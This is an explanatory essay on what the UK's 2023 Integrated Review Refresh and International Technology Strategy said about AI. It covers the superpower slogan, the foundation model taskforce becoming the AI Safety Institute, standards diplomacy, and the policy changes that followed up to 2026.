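# The UK's International Technology Strategy and Integrated Review Refresh of 2023: What They Said About AI

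## The "science and technology superpower" aim and the road to March 2023

In March 2023 the British government published two policy papers, nine days apart, on how it planned to deal with a more dangerous world and the technologies changing it, including artificial intelligence (AI). Rishi Sunak, then Prime Minister, presented the first, the UK government's *Integrated Review Refresh 2023* (2023), to Parliament on 13 March. The Refresh covers national security and foreign policy as a whole, including the war in Ukraine, China, defence spending, energy supply, and technology as one source of national strength. James Cleverly, the Foreign Secretary, and Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, jointly presented the second, the UK government's *International Technology Strategy* (2023), on 22 March. The Technology Strategy is narrower and covers how Britain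 should use diplomacy to shape technology abroad and profit from it at home.

Although much of the Refresh concerns diplomacy, it was the Prime Minister's paper, not one from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO), Britain's foreign ministry. Of the two papers, the FCDO put its name only to the Technology Strategy, which it shared with Donelan's department. The Refresh also ranked above the Technology Strategy. In it, Sunak's government set priorities for every department, leaving the detail of its international technology work to the Technology Strategy. That detail included supply chains and technical standards, which are agreed and usually voluntary specifications for how companies build, test or connect a technology.

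Sunak had created Donelan's ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), about a month earlier, in February 2023, by combining parts of the business and culture ministries. In the Refresh he made it responsible for coordinating the government's science and technology work and gave its Secretary of State a permanent seat on the National Security Council.

The American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers questions and writes text on request, at the end of November 2022, and Google announced a rival, Bard, in February 2023. Both ran on foundation models, which are large AI models that a developer trains on broad data and that people can then adapt to many tasks. Large language models, which work with text, are the best-known kind. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 14 March, the day after the Refresh. When the Refresh came out, the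 public had been able to use ChatGPT for less than four months, and most of the policy that ministers were building on was older than that.

### The aim as the government set it in 2021

Sunak inherited the ambition to make Britain a "science and technology superpower" from Boris Johnson. Johnson's government had set it out in the Integrated Review, *Global Britain in a Competitive Age* (2021), which combined defence, security, development and foreign policy in one strategy after Britain left the European Union. The government hoped that by 2030 other countries would recognise Britain as such a superpower, and that it would rank at least third in the world on "relevant performance measures" for research and innovation and have a leading edge in critical fields such as AI.

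The government did not say in that passage which measures were relevant. It wrote of "remaining" at least third, although the Global Innovation Index, which it cited in the same paper, ranked Britain fourth. It wanted the status because it expected states to compete increasingly through science and technology, and expected the countries that led in the critical technologies to lead in world affairs too.

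Britain could not lead in all of them, and the Integrated Review included a model for choosing, which the government called "own, collaborate, access".

Owning a technology means leading in it at home, from discovery to large-scale manufacture and sale. The review's closest example is quantum computing, which uses quantum mechanics to make calculations beyond the reach of ordinary machines. The government promised grants, contracts for prototypes and a National Quantum Computing Centre to build a domestic industry. Collaboration suits fields where Britain can contribute something distinctive, and the government pointed to Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Access means acquiring from elsewhere what Britain will not make. One tool was the options-based deal, in which a buyer pays for the right to obtain a technology later without inventing it or buying it outright.

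The government admitted that the categories overlap, since even a technology that Britain owns will depend on foreign partners and suppliers. It planned to apply the model first where the social and economic benefit was greatest or where progress would help with a pressing global problem. It would then turn to fields where Britain could lead or where relying on suppliers outside its alliances was too risky.

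In the Integrated Review's case study on AI, the government described a partnership with industry and universities worth nearly £1 billion, fellowships to attract talent, and growing use of AI in defence and intelligence. It did not say there whether Britain should own AI, develop it with allies or buy it. That omission mattered little in 2021, but became much more important once a handful of companies, most of them American, had the foundation models in greatest demand.

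The review also used the term "regulatory diplomacy" to mean bringing together foreign governments, standards bodies and industry to influence rules, norms and technical standards, above all in fields where few rules yet existed.

### Two committees lose patience

Sixteen months later, members of Parliament concluded that little of this diplomacy was happening. The House of Commons Foreign Affairs Committee, which scrutinises the FCDO, published its report *Encoding values* on 8 July 2022. In a summary of the report, the members called the government's response to the challenges of emerging technology "incoherent and muted". They worried that authoritarian states, particularly Russia and China, were trying to rewrite the rules for technology, and that technical standards gave those states a way to do it. Companies all over the world build products to these standards, so the states and firms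 that write them can settle how much privacy or state control a product allows.

The committee found that ministers had neglected to develop a strategy for the global governance of technology, and that nobody outside government could tell where Britain stood on standards for data sharing and privacy. It warned that Britain risked becoming "a rule-taker rather than a rule-maker". It said Britain was missing from US-EU talks on technology and had not done enough to win over countries such as India and Brazil, which might otherwise move towards the authoritarian model. It asked the FCDO to name one minister clearly responsible for this work. It also found that ministers' actions at home did not match their words, because the government seldom used its powers when foreign buyers moved strategically important firms overseas.

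The government's reply, which the Foreign Affairs Committee (2022) published on 24 October, was friendly. The FCDO announced a Technology Centre of Expertise, which was to share British know-how with developing countries, a larger network of technology envoys, and an exchange programme that would place its officials in technology companies. These measures would add to the ministry's skills and reach, but the committee's main complaint had been the lack of a strategy, and they did not provide one. Alicia Kearns, by then the committee's chair, welcomed the announcements and said the committee was waiting for the "forthcoming International Technology Strategy". The Technology Strategy of March 2023 was therefore partly an overdue answer to Parliament.

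The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee questioned the superpower aim itself in its report *"Science and technology superpower": more than a slogan?*, published on 4 August 2022. The committee liked the ambition and the promise of more research money but could not find a plan. Research Professional News quoted its complaint that governments had undermined British research by frequently changing policy and dropping supposedly long-term strategies after a few years.

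When the Lords debated the report on 7 June 2023, a member of the committee was blunter, calling the slogan vague and saying the committee had not known "what being a science superpower was intended to feel like" (Parallel Parliament, 2023). Britain had plenty of strategies for single sectors, but they did not fit into one list of priorities. The committee had urged ministers to be clear about which capabilities Britain would develop itself and which it would share or obtain from others. In other words, peers could not see how the government was using its "own, collaborate, access" model a year and a half after announcing it.

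### The Science and Technology Framework

The government took seven months to respond, publishing its *Government response to "Science and technology superpower"* (2023) on 6 March 2023. On the same day it released *The UK Science and Technology Framework* (2023), which was close to the plan the peers had wanted. Both papers that followed later in March are based on this Framework.

It has ten lines of action. Under the first, the government chose the technologies that mattered most. The other nine are the means of helping them along:

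- publicising British strengths
- investment in research and development (R&D)
- skills
- finance for young companies
- government purchasing
- international partnerships
- laboratories and computing
- regulation and technical standards
- a more inventive public sector

Departments were in charge of an action plan for each line, with the FCDO leading on international work and the Treasury on finance. A cabinet committee under the Prime Minister was to oversee them all.

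Officials assessed more than 50 technologies against eight criteria, including national security, market potential and how Britain compared with other countries. They chose five: AI, quantum technologies, semiconductors, future telecommunications and engineering biology, which applies engineering methods to the design of biological systems. This partly met the peers' complaint about priorities, but their question about routes remained open because the government said only that the own, collaborate, access framework would guide the plans it had yet to write for each technology. On standards, the government now wanted Britain to be "a top tier author of international rules", which reads like a direct reply to the charge of rule-taking.

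Funding was the Framework's weak point. The government announced £370 million alongside it. In *The Science and Technology Framework*, written for the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), which lobbies for research funding, Rathbone (2023) compared that sum with the £1.6 billion that the R&D budget had lost a few weeks earlier. When MPs pressed Donelan on the missing money, she did not say whether it would be returned.

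### Measuring a reputation

The Framework also changed the test of whether Britain had become a superpower from performance, for which nobody had specified measures in 2021, to perception. By 2030, the government wrote, its own polling would show that the world saw Britain as a top-three nation, and the leader in Europe, for the strength of its science and technology system. Cleverly and Donelan repeated this target in the Technology Strategy.

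Perception is arguably worth measuring, because researchers and investors choose between countries based on what they believe about them, and those beliefs can take years to catch up with the facts. The government made roughly this argument in the Framework, saying that people at home and abroad would have the confidence to commit time and money if they recognised Britain's strengths. Reputation probably helps in diplomacy too, since a government that others think knowledgeable about AI can more easily bring them to a meeting.

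The poll had serious faults, though, as a test of the whole aim. When it set the target, the government did not say whom it would ask, what the question would be, or where Britain stood at the start. Investors in California and scientists in India might well rank countries differently. The government would also be assessing its own performance while trying to influence the result. Under the same line of action, it planned an advertising campaign on the American West Coast to improve investors' opinion of British technology. If the campaign worked, the score could rise without any improvement in British science or technology.

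A good reputation can also rest on old achievements and hide current weaknesses. *Can the UK be a 'Science and Technology Superpower'?*, from the defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), noted that British R&D spending was not world-leading as a share of the economy, and that the country seemed stuck with low productivity and wide gaps between its regions. An opinion poll also cannot show whether Britain can count on getting a technology when it needs it, which is the question behind own, collaborate, access. Britain could, for example, come third in the poll while buying all its advanced AI models from abroad.

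The government could have used better tests than the poll. In a letter titled *The UK as a science and technology superpower*, the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the Prime Minister, had defined that status mostly by investment. It wanted spending on science, engineering and technology to rise by at least half, and the share that comes from business to rise from 55% to 75%. Both figures could be checked against national statistics. The government did put some countable goals in the Framework, such as raising public R&D investment outside the south-east of England by at least 40%, but it tied Britain's rank in the world to the poll alone. Cleverly and Donelan seem to have sensed the problem, because they added in the Technology Strategy that being a superpower also meant working more closely with other leading nations and applying science to global problems, not just challenging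 the rankings.

### What became of the phrase

Labour won the general election of July 2024, and on 28 April 2025 it replaced the Framework with the UK government's *Science and Technology Framework* (2025). The new version keeps the same ten headings and five technologies, though telecoms has a new name. It omits the word "superpower", the poll and the goal of a particular standing by 2030, so nobody will find out whether Britain would have met that goal. In a comparison for CaSE, *What has changed in the new Science and Technology Framework?*, Derby (2025) noted that the government had also removed the lead departments and most of the specific commitments, and had published the document without a minister's foreword. Labour was treating the ten headings as a checklist for its other plans, especially its industrial strategy.

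A "top three" aim returned with a different meaning in the UK government's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* of June 2025. Labour set out to make Britain one of the three best places in the world to start, fund and expand a fast-growing technology business by 2035. It chose business investment, which statisticians can count, as a key measure of success.

DSIT, the department Sunak had built to deliver the superpower aim, lasted a little over three years. Andy Burnham, who succeeded Keir Starmer as Prime Minister in July 2026, broke it up within days. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet of 22 July, science went to an enlarged business department, and AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office along with the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models. Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment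 for the Institute for Government, called the break-up a mistake because DSIT had just got through the disruption of being created. Burnham's own slogan is "innovation nation", and he wants Britain to be the world's leading one, according to CaSE's *What does the new Government mean for R&D?* (2026).

The Lords had warned in 2022 about long-term strategies that last only a few years, and the superpower aim proved to be another. Chatham House, the foreign-policy institute, made much the same diagnosis in *Can a Burnham government make Britain a global leader in science and technology?* (July 2026), arguing that Britain had enough ambition but too little sustained focus. It recommended the 2023 national quantum strategy as a model, because in it the government had picked areas of real advantage and set measurable objectives.

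The question of what Britain should own remained after the "science and technology superpower" slogan fell out of use. In July 2026 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee presented a report on science diplomacy. Its statement to the House, reproduced in Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee*, asked the government for a clearer international strategy. A day earlier the Secretary of State had named the most advanced AI models, computer chips and computing power as parts of AI in which she wanted Britain to have its own capability, and the committee asked for more clarity of that kind.

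## The Integrated Review Refresh: AI as a source of national advantage

Sunak's main conclusion in the Refresh was that the world would become more dangerous unless democracies did more to "out-cooperate and out-compete" the states causing instability. In 2021 ministers had picked out four trends that would shape the decade: shifts in global power, competition between states, rapid technological change, and problems that cross borders, such as climate change. Two years later the government still thought these were the right trends, but believed they were moving faster than it had expected. Russia had invaded Ukraine and was drawing closer to China and Iran. The government now saw "systemic competition", a contest between states over the nature of the international order, as the main reason security was getting worse.

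The Integrated Review Refresh set out four pillars. The first was to shape the international environment by working on rules and institutions with allies and, where possible, with others. The second was deterrence and defence, centred on NATO. The third was resilience, which meant reducing the weaknesses that a crisis or a hostile state could exploit, such as dependence on imported energy. The fourth was "strategic advantage", which the government defined as Britain's ability to achieve its objectives compared with its competitors. The government said this underpinned the other three, because a country with its own strengths is harder to coerce and more useful to its friends. Science and technology came first under this pillar, and most of what the government wrote about AI is there.

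### Where AI appears

The Integrated Review Refresh is a long paper, but little of it is about AI. In his foreword, Sunak mentions AI as an existing British strength, placing the country in the world's top five for innovation, AI and cyber.

The Integrated Review Refresh later described AI as a danger. Among the changes since 2021, the government noted that AI had advanced and become more widely available, and that such advances made it easier to harm countries and people from a distance, sometimes anonymously. It gave no example of an attack that used AI, but discussed commercial spyware, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) and other cyber weapons. It concluded that Britain should work with technology companies and promote norms of responsible behaviour.

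Under the first pillar, the government treated AI as part of the "emerging digital and technology order", the rules, standards and institutions that govern digital technology across borders. It shared the Foreign Affairs Committee's worry about authoritarian states, which were supplying other countries with digital infrastructure and arguing for state control in international bodies. Ministers planned to promote open and democratic standards through the G7, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the Global Partnership on AI and Britain's own AI Standards Hub, which helps companies and researchers take part in writing standards.

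The fourth pillar repeats the Science and Technology Framework's list of five priority technologies, including AI. For each, the government promised assured access, a strong voice in how other countries develop and use it, a way to manage supply-chain risks, and a plan to protect any British lead. It also promised to encourage investment in data-sharing, since developers need large amounts of data to build AI. Finally, it planned a new hub that would use AI and data science to help officials make sense of open-source intelligence, which is information that anyone can find or buy.

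The Refresh does not mention AI in its pillars on defence and resilience, although these cover disinformation, cyber-attacks and the modernisation of the armed forces, all of which AI was likely to change. The one passage that presents AI as a danger is about people misusing it. The Refresh never mentions that AI itself might cause a catastrophe, for instance if people lost control of it, and it uses the word "existential" only for the threats from climate change and biodiversity loss.

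### The taskforce on foundation models

The government's main new promise on AI was a taskforce of officials and industry experts, reporting to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. It cited the launch of ChatGPT and the announcement of Google Bard as the reason. The taskforce was to "advance UK sovereign capability in foundation models", and one of its first jobs was to recommend where the government should act and invest. Sovereign capability usually means being able to build or run a technology without depending on another country. In the terms of the 2021 review, ministers were leaning towards owning foundation models, or at least part of them. They did not mention safety when they described the taskforce's work.

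Six weeks later, on 24 April 2023, the taskforce received an initial £100 million, on top of £900 million for computing in that spring's Budget, according to the UK Government's press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*. Ministers now spoke of "safe and reliable" models, but still meant models that Britain would build and use. The law firm Akin Gump's *The United Kingdom announces that it will devote £100 million* (2023) described the aim as technology to rival ChatGPT, with health care and education among the sectors to benefit. UKAuthority's *Government to set up expert AI taskforce* reported that the taskforce would copy the Vaccine Taskforce of the Covid-19 pandemic, with an early focus on public services.

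By June the taskforce's purpose had changed. In the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers said it would "lead vital AI safety research". Hogarth, an investor, had recently argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race towards what he called "God-like" AI. In his call for recruits, reproduced in the forum post *UK Foundation Model Task Force Expression of Interest*, he wrote, "We have £100m to spend on AI safety". Ministers had announced that £100 million in April for building British capability. Computer Weekly's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to chair AI Foundation Model Taskforce* reported that a key part of the job was to carry out safety research before Sunak's planned global summit.

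The change probably also suited the budget, since £100 million was little for competing with the American companies building foundation models but could pay for a strong team of researchers to test their models. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023) listed Hogarth as chair of the "Frontier AI Taskforce" when he gave evidence to its inquiry on 12 September. Frontier models are the most capable ones. In November 2023 Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 Starmer's government renamed it the AI Security Institute to emphasise crime and national security.

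The taskforce did little to give Britain sovereign capability in foundation models, because it stopped pursuing that goal, but it was more successful as a source of influence. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister told the Lords on 16 June 2026 that the institute had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable, two models from the American company Anthropic, before their release. Britain had early access to some of the world's strongest models without building one, though it still depended on the companies' willingness to share them.

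### Institutions, arms control and China

Some of the Refresh's general foreign policy is also relevant to Britain's later AI diplomacy. The government promised to "engage creatively where there are gaps" in international institutions that deal with technology, and there were many. Nearly every state belongs to the United Nations, but companies have little say there. The G7 can agree more easily but excludes China and India. Ministers wanted to build smaller groups of like-minded countries as well as worldwide coalitions that included companies and civil society. They also wanted to win over the "digital deciders", countries that had not settled on either an open or a state-controlled approach to the internet. They did not explain how they would engage creatively, and they did not propose a summit on AI.

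Traditional arms control treaties limit the weapons states may possess, for example by capping the number of missiles. The government also wanted rules on how states behave. Britain had already accepted one in space by promising not to carry out destructive tests of ground-launched anti-satellite missiles. The government said it would seek such norms in more areas, without ruling out formal agreements on capabilities. It also wanted companies and technologists to help states understand the risks of dual-use technologies, which have civilian and military uses, and to help set standards for them.

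It did not apply this approach to AI by name, but the approach fits AI fairly well. Inspectors can count missiles, but software is easy to copy, and the same model can help a doctor or a hacker. Private companies also know more than most governments about how their models work. The drawback is that a state can break its promise to behave well, and other states may find this hard to detect when software is involved.

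The government's policy on China had three strands, "protect, align and engage". It would protect Britain by guarding supply chains, universities and any lead in technology, and would put national security first whenever aims conflicted. It would align with allies because, it admitted, Britain alone had "limited agency" over what the Chinese Communist Party did. It would engage by continuing to talk to Beijing, directly and in international bodies, and by cooperating where it could on problems such as climate change and global health. It also doubled funding for expertise on China across government.

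AI could come under any of these strands. Ministers wanted to protect British AI from China and work with democracies on rules for it, but they had also written that there could be "no stable international order without dialogue", even with rivals. Although they did not include AI among the problems on which they hoped to cooperate with China, the engage strand left room for such cooperation, which Sunak used when he invited China to the Bletchley summit later that year.

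### How critics received it

The most direct criticism of the government's approach to AI came within days, in the *Response to the 'Integrated Review Refresh 2023'* (March 2023) from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks. The centre complained that ministers had dropped the 2021 review's reference to "low-probability, catastrophic-impact events" and had consistently presented AI as an opportunity for innovation when they should have recognised it as a risk too. "Consistently" is slightly unfair, given the passage on remote harm, though that passage led to no policy specific to AI. The centre named disinformation, cyber-attacks and threats to critical infrastructure as risks, but its response did not ask the government to plan for losing control of AI.

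The government was reforming its National Security Risk Assessment, the internal exercise in which officials rank dangers to the country, to look further ahead, consider several scenarios and update its findings continuously. It was also creating a separate process for "chronic" risks, such as disinformation, that do their damage gradually. The centre welcomed the longer timescales and rolling reviews but noted that an extreme risk can also be sudden. Better methods would help only if officials applied them to AI, and the Refresh did not say whether they would. The centre also wanted Britain to campaign for an international forum on extreme global risks, and Sunak did something similar for AI that November.

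Other critics focused on money. The Berlin institute SWP's *From "Global Britain" to Realpolitik* (2023) found the new strategy more sober than its predecessor, but observed that it still committed Britain to a larger role in both Europe and the Indo-Pacific with only slightly more resources. The Centre for European Reform's *The best national security that (no) money can buy?* (2023) joked that the "integration" did not extend to the Treasury. RUSI's *How Refreshing?* (2023) calculated that defence would probably lose purchasing power despite an extra £5 billion over two years and another £6 billion over the following three. It also argued that the government was exaggerating in calling Britain's strengths in science and technology "unique". Rethinking Security's *Stick and Twist* (2023) objected to "big bets" on nuclear energy and technological competition.

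Ministers could reply to such complaints that the Refresh was not part of a spending review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets. They had also promised £20 billion a year for R&D by 2024/25. Sunak argued more broadly that Britain owed its strength to specialisation as well as size, and could achieve more by working with its allies. That is a reasonable strategy for a medium-sized country, but it requires choosing what to specialise in. The government had announced a push for sovereign AI capability before deciding which parts of the technology Britain needed to control.

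### The 2025 strategies

Labour replaced the Refresh with two papers in June 2025. John Bew, who had been foreign policy adviser to successive prime ministers, wrote the national security strategies of 2021 and 2023 and then led work on the new one, according to the Hoover Institution (2025), where he is a visiting fellow.

AI became much more prominent in UK defence policy after the Refresh, whose defence pillar had not mentioned it. The UK Government's *The Strategic Defence Review 2025* (2025), written by three outside experts, made greater use of AI and autonomous systems an "immediate priority" for conventional forces. It drew on the war in Ukraine, where cheap drones had destroyed expensive equipment. The review recommended a protected fund for military AI and a digital "targeting web", due in 2027, to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The government accepted all 62 recommendations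 and promised more than £1 billion for the web. The review also discussed artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It called forecasts of the technology's arrival "uncertain but shortening" and predicted profound implications for defence.

The UK Government's *National Security Strategy 2025* (2025), published on 24 June, kept sovereign capability and made it one of three main themes, alongside security at home and strength abroad. But Starmer's ministers were more modest about what it meant for AI. As the trade association techUK's *National Security Strategy sets out new government spending commitments* (2025) explained, they accepted that complete independence would not always be possible. Britain would build a "baseline" of its own, become strong in selected parts of the technology, and get others through reciprocal deals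 with allies. This is close to "own, collaborate, access". Anthony Finkelstein, a computer scientist who had helped write a paper behind the 2021 review, told a parliamentary committee that some of the new strategy's terms had their "distant origin" in that review.

Ministers also separated the two jobs that had competed for the taskforce's £100 million in 2023. They kept the AI Security Institute to study risks and gave a new Sovereign AI Unit the task of building British capability. In a written answer of October 2025, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the minister Kanishka Narayan said the unit was backed by £500 million and would take stakes in British companies. The government was also spending over £1 billion to increase public computing power for AI research at least twentyfold by 2030, and up to £750 million on a supercomputer in Edinburgh.

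## The International Technology Strategy: principles, standards and partnerships for AI

The International Technology Strategy, published nine days after the Refresh, promised "a proactive approach to AI safety and existential risks". The Refresh had not counted AI among existential threats. An existential risk is one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The strategy does not explain how AI might create one, and the phrase takes up half a sentence in a long paper that is mostly about trade, research, telecoms and diplomacy.

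The paper begins with four principles for the technology Britain wanted to see in the world: open, responsible, secure and resilient. It then sets out six strategic priorities, which are critical technologies and data, international partnerships, governance based on British values, help for developing countries, economic growth, and security. It also lists ten priority actions, such as appointing more technology envoys and promoting British technology through embassies.

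None of the ten actions is specific to AI, although one concerns Britain's seat on the council of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology. Most of what ministers promised on AI is in a short chapter with its own list of five aims, under the first strategic priority. A reasonable explanation is that envoys and partnerships can serve any technology. But the boldest ideas on AI were therefore missing from the list that Parliament was most likely to check later.

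### The four principles applied to AI

On openness, the government wanted international rules for AI that encouraged innovation and were interoperable, so that a company that met one country's requirements would not have to start again in another. It also promised to "reject efforts to adopt and apply AI technologies to support authoritarianism".

In the strategy, responsible AI meant AI developed in line with democratic norms and the rule of law. Ministers hoped to write these values into international agreements. They also wanted standards that gave practical guidance on privacy, safety, the diversity of the AI workforce, human rights abuses, and algorithmic bias, where a system treats some groups unfairly.

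Under the secure principle, the government would work with trusted partners to keep British expertise and intellectual property away from hostile states, and would use AI to improve cyber security while guarding against attacks that used AI.

For AI, resilience meant assessing current and emerging risks, raising them in "global conversations" and preparing an early response with key allies, companies and universities, whereas for semiconductors and telecoms it largely concerned supply chains. Ministers also wanted AI to be robust, trustworthy and "appropriately explainable".

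Few democratic governments would object to these principles, which makes them useful for finding partners but less useful for making decisions. The principles can conflict, for example when openness is a reason to share research or models and security is a reason to withhold them. The government's formula for research collaboration, "as open as possible and as secure as necessary", describes this trade-off but not how to resolve it.

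### Five priorities, one of them new

Ministers gave two reasons why AI is hard to govern. It adapts by learning from data, which can make its results difficult to explain, and it can act with some autonomy, which makes it difficult to decide who is responsible for what it does. They planned to define the scope of Britain's own AI rules by these two characteristics.

The International Technology Strategy set five international priorities for AI. The first, which was mainly domestic, was to carry out the National AI Strategy of 2021 and make sure that British rules encouraged responsible innovation. The second was to carry out the Defence AI Strategy, including its promise to champion safe and responsible military AI abroad.

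The third was to promote ways of governing AI that do not depend on legislation, such as technical standards and assurance. Assurance covers audits, tests and other checks that a system works as its developer claims. This approach suited a government that did not want to legislate on AI early and could more easily offer other countries expertise than a law to copy.

Under the fourth priority, Britain would play a leading part in discussions of AI at the OECD, the Council of Europe and the UN. It would also do more in groups that include companies and researchers, such as the Global Partnership on AI.

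The fifth was to start an "inclusive international dialogue" on the current and future risks of AI. Ministers gave the example of "general AI systems", their term for possible future AI with broad abilities. They expected such systems to bring challenges well beyond those of 2023, and wanted countries to steer the technology in a "peaceful, human-aligned direction". Researchers call an AI system aligned when it pursues the goals people intend, so the wording suggests that ministers were worried about what AI might do by itself as well as how people might misuse it.

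In the National AI Strategy, ministers had already said that they took the long-term risk of non-aligned general AI seriously. In 2023 they added a diplomatic task. This fifth priority committed Britain to starting something new, while the other four relied on existing strategies, tools and organisations.

The dialogue was also the vaguest of the five. Ministers named no host, date or participants, and did not say whether it should produce a treaty, a research programme or just better understanding. A reader in March 2023 could easily have assumed it would be just another working group. Elsewhere, the chapter covers more ordinary problems, including a diagram of "barriers to ethical AI" from an earlier report by the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The diagram lists poor data, missing skills, thin evidence about public attitudes, weak market incentives and unclear regulation.

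### How an AI standard comes about

Like the Foreign Affairs Committee, Cleverly and Donelan worried that rival states could use technical standards to shape important technologies. A good example of how that influence works is ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI, including who is responsible, how staff assess risks and how they correct problems.

It comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which share a subcommittee on AI. The subcommittee's members are national standards organisations, so the British government has no vote there. The British Standards Institution (BSI), which is independent of government, represents the UK.

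A new standard usually starts as a proposal from one of these national members. If enough of the others support it and offer experts, a working group writes a draft. Members comment and the experts revise the text, which can take years. The national bodies then vote on a near-final draft. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote approve it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. ISO and IEC published 42001 in December 2023.

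Each country has one vote on a standard, so Britain's vote counts as much as China's or the United States' and cannot block a standard by itself. Britain has most of its influence earlier, when experts choose definitions and wording. Regularly sending good engineers to those discussions, and paying for their time, can influence a standard more than a minister's speech later.

Companies are free to ignore such a standard, but many will have to follow it in practice. Large customers can require it in their contracts. World Trade Organization rules also require governments to base their technical regulations on international standards in most cases, so a definition agreed by a few dozen experts may become law in a country that had no expert involved. Governments have a commercial as well as a political reason to care, because firms that already work the way the standard describes save money.

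The government's AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute runs with BSI and the National Physical Laboratory, can help with the early stage. It keeps a database of AI standards, trains people and encourages small companies and civil society groups to take part. But it has no vote at ISO and cannot make anyone follow a standard.

In 2022 the ITU's member governments elected Britain to its 48-member council, which oversees budgets and plans between the main conferences held every four years. A council member can influence how the ITU spends its money and which work it favours, but has no special say over the text of a standard on facial recognition, for example, because separate study groups write the standards. Much of the general work on AI standards takes place at ISO and IEC, where the ITU seat doesn't help.

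Three years later, ministers still thought standards deserved more attention. In the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) of 17 March, Lord Vallance, the science minister, called standards bodies "the unloved part" of the system, although their decisions last for decades. Rhys Bowen, a DSIT official, said the government was strengthening its posts in Geneva for the ITU and in Paris for the OECD, which had recently worked on AI standards. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, an engineer who knew telecoms standards well, said Britain had once led on standards and then left them to private companies. She asked how many people now worked on them. Bowen said a DSIT team coordinated the work but gave no number. Burnham broke up DSIT four months later.

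### Three kinds of alliance

Britain's agreements with single countries were the most flexible of the partnerships in the Technology Strategy. Britain and the United States had a declaration on AI research and, from 2022, a Comprehensive Dialogue on Technology and Data. They also ran prize competitions for privacy-enhancing technologies, which let researchers learn from data while protecting the people it describes. Britain had begun a Digital Partnership with Japan in December 2022, which was especially valuable because of Japan's place in the semiconductor supply chain. Britain's trade agreement with Australia has a chapter on innovation that lets officials compare their approaches to regulating AI.

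Britain already had a Digital Economy Agreement with Singapore. In June 2023 Oliver Dowden, the Deputy Prime Minister, signed two more agreements there, on emerging technologies and data, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Britain and Singapore forge closer links centred on emerging tech*. Governments can conclude such deals quickly and tailor them to each partner, but many commit the two sides to little more than regular talks.

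Security alliances allow closer cooperation among fewer countries. AUKUS, the pact between Australia, Britain and the United States, is best known for submarines but also covers AI, quantum technologies and cyber capabilities. In NATO, Britain and Estonia host an accelerator that helps companies develop technology for defence. Their small membership lets allies share military secrets but makes these groups a poor place to negotiate rules for the whole world.

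Multilateral bodies are better for that, though they differ widely in membership and powers. The OECD's AI Principles, which Britain supports, are voluntary guidelines agreed mainly by rich democracies. The Global Partnership on AI, which Britain helped to found, brought governments together with outside experts and became part of the OECD's work in 2024. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, can draft treaties, and Britain signed its convention on AI in September 2024. The UN includes nearly every state, including those whose influence Cleverly and Donelan wanted to resist.

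### A contest of values and an "inclusive" dialogue

In their joint written statement to Parliament on 22 March, the two ministers said competition between authoritarian and liberal values "will define how technologies shape our future". Cleverly wrote in his foreword to the Technology Strategy that he wanted "the free world" to shape global standards. It is hard to see at first how a dialogue on AI risk could be both part of that contest and inclusive.

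Ministers may have meant "inclusive" in a modest sense. They praised the Future Tech Forum, which Britain hosted in 2021, for its inclusive approach, and its participants were partner countries, companies and other interested groups. The OECD forum that was to continue its work was for "like-minded governments" and their guests. On this reading, the AI dialogue would have included more kinds of participants but no rival countries. The International Technology Strategy never names China, so ministers did not have to say whether it was welcome.

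This reading doesn't fit well with the risk they had in mind. If a general AI system could cause a catastrophe, it would matter little whether a democracy or an autocracy had built it, and a discussion without China would leave out one of the few countries likely to build one. Rivals can also compete over some uses of a technology while cooperating to prevent accidents, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons. Britain could oppose AI censorship and still discuss with Beijing how to test a dangerous model.

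Even so, the two aims interfere with each other. Ministers wanted tighter export controls on sensitive technology and wider international limits on dual-use goods. A government that expects to be the target of such controls may suspect that talk of safety is another way to hold it back. It also has little reason to describe its most advanced systems to a country that says it is trying to win "the global battle for technology influence". The Technology Strategy does not say which aim should take priority, so Sunak had to decide that himself when he drew up the guest list for Bletchley.

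### What the government delivered

Ministers promised to create "the world's most extensive and capable technology diplomacy network". It was modelled on the role of Joe White, an entrepreneur and investor then serving in San Francisco as consul-general and Technology Envoy to the United States. Computer Weekly's *UK government launches international tech strategy as tool of diplomacy* reported that envoys to Europe and the Indo-Pacific would join him. White left the post in 2024, according to the UK government's *Joe White MBE*. It is unclear whether ministers ever appointed the other two envoys.

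By 2026, ministers and officials had shifted their emphasis away from tech envoys, and did not mention them in evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Seema Malhotra, a Foreign Office minister, talked instead about the Science and Technology Network, which has around 130 staff in 65 locations and had helped to arrange an AI summit with south-east Asian countries in Malaysia. The network is wide, but an average of two people per location is not many to cover everything from quantum computing to vaccines.

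The Technology Centre of Expertise, which was meant to offer developing countries an alternative to help from authoritarian states, took much longer than planned. The law firm Wiggin noted at the launch that the first pilots were due later in 2023. Five days after the Technology Strategy was published, the FCDO's *Technology Centre of Expertise* (2023) invited potential contractors to an online event and described the centre's two parts, a fund for research on technology and its governance, and a service providing technical help to partner governments. In a 2024 answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the FCDO said it had chosen four pilot projects in Africa and Asia and would launch the full programme in 2025.

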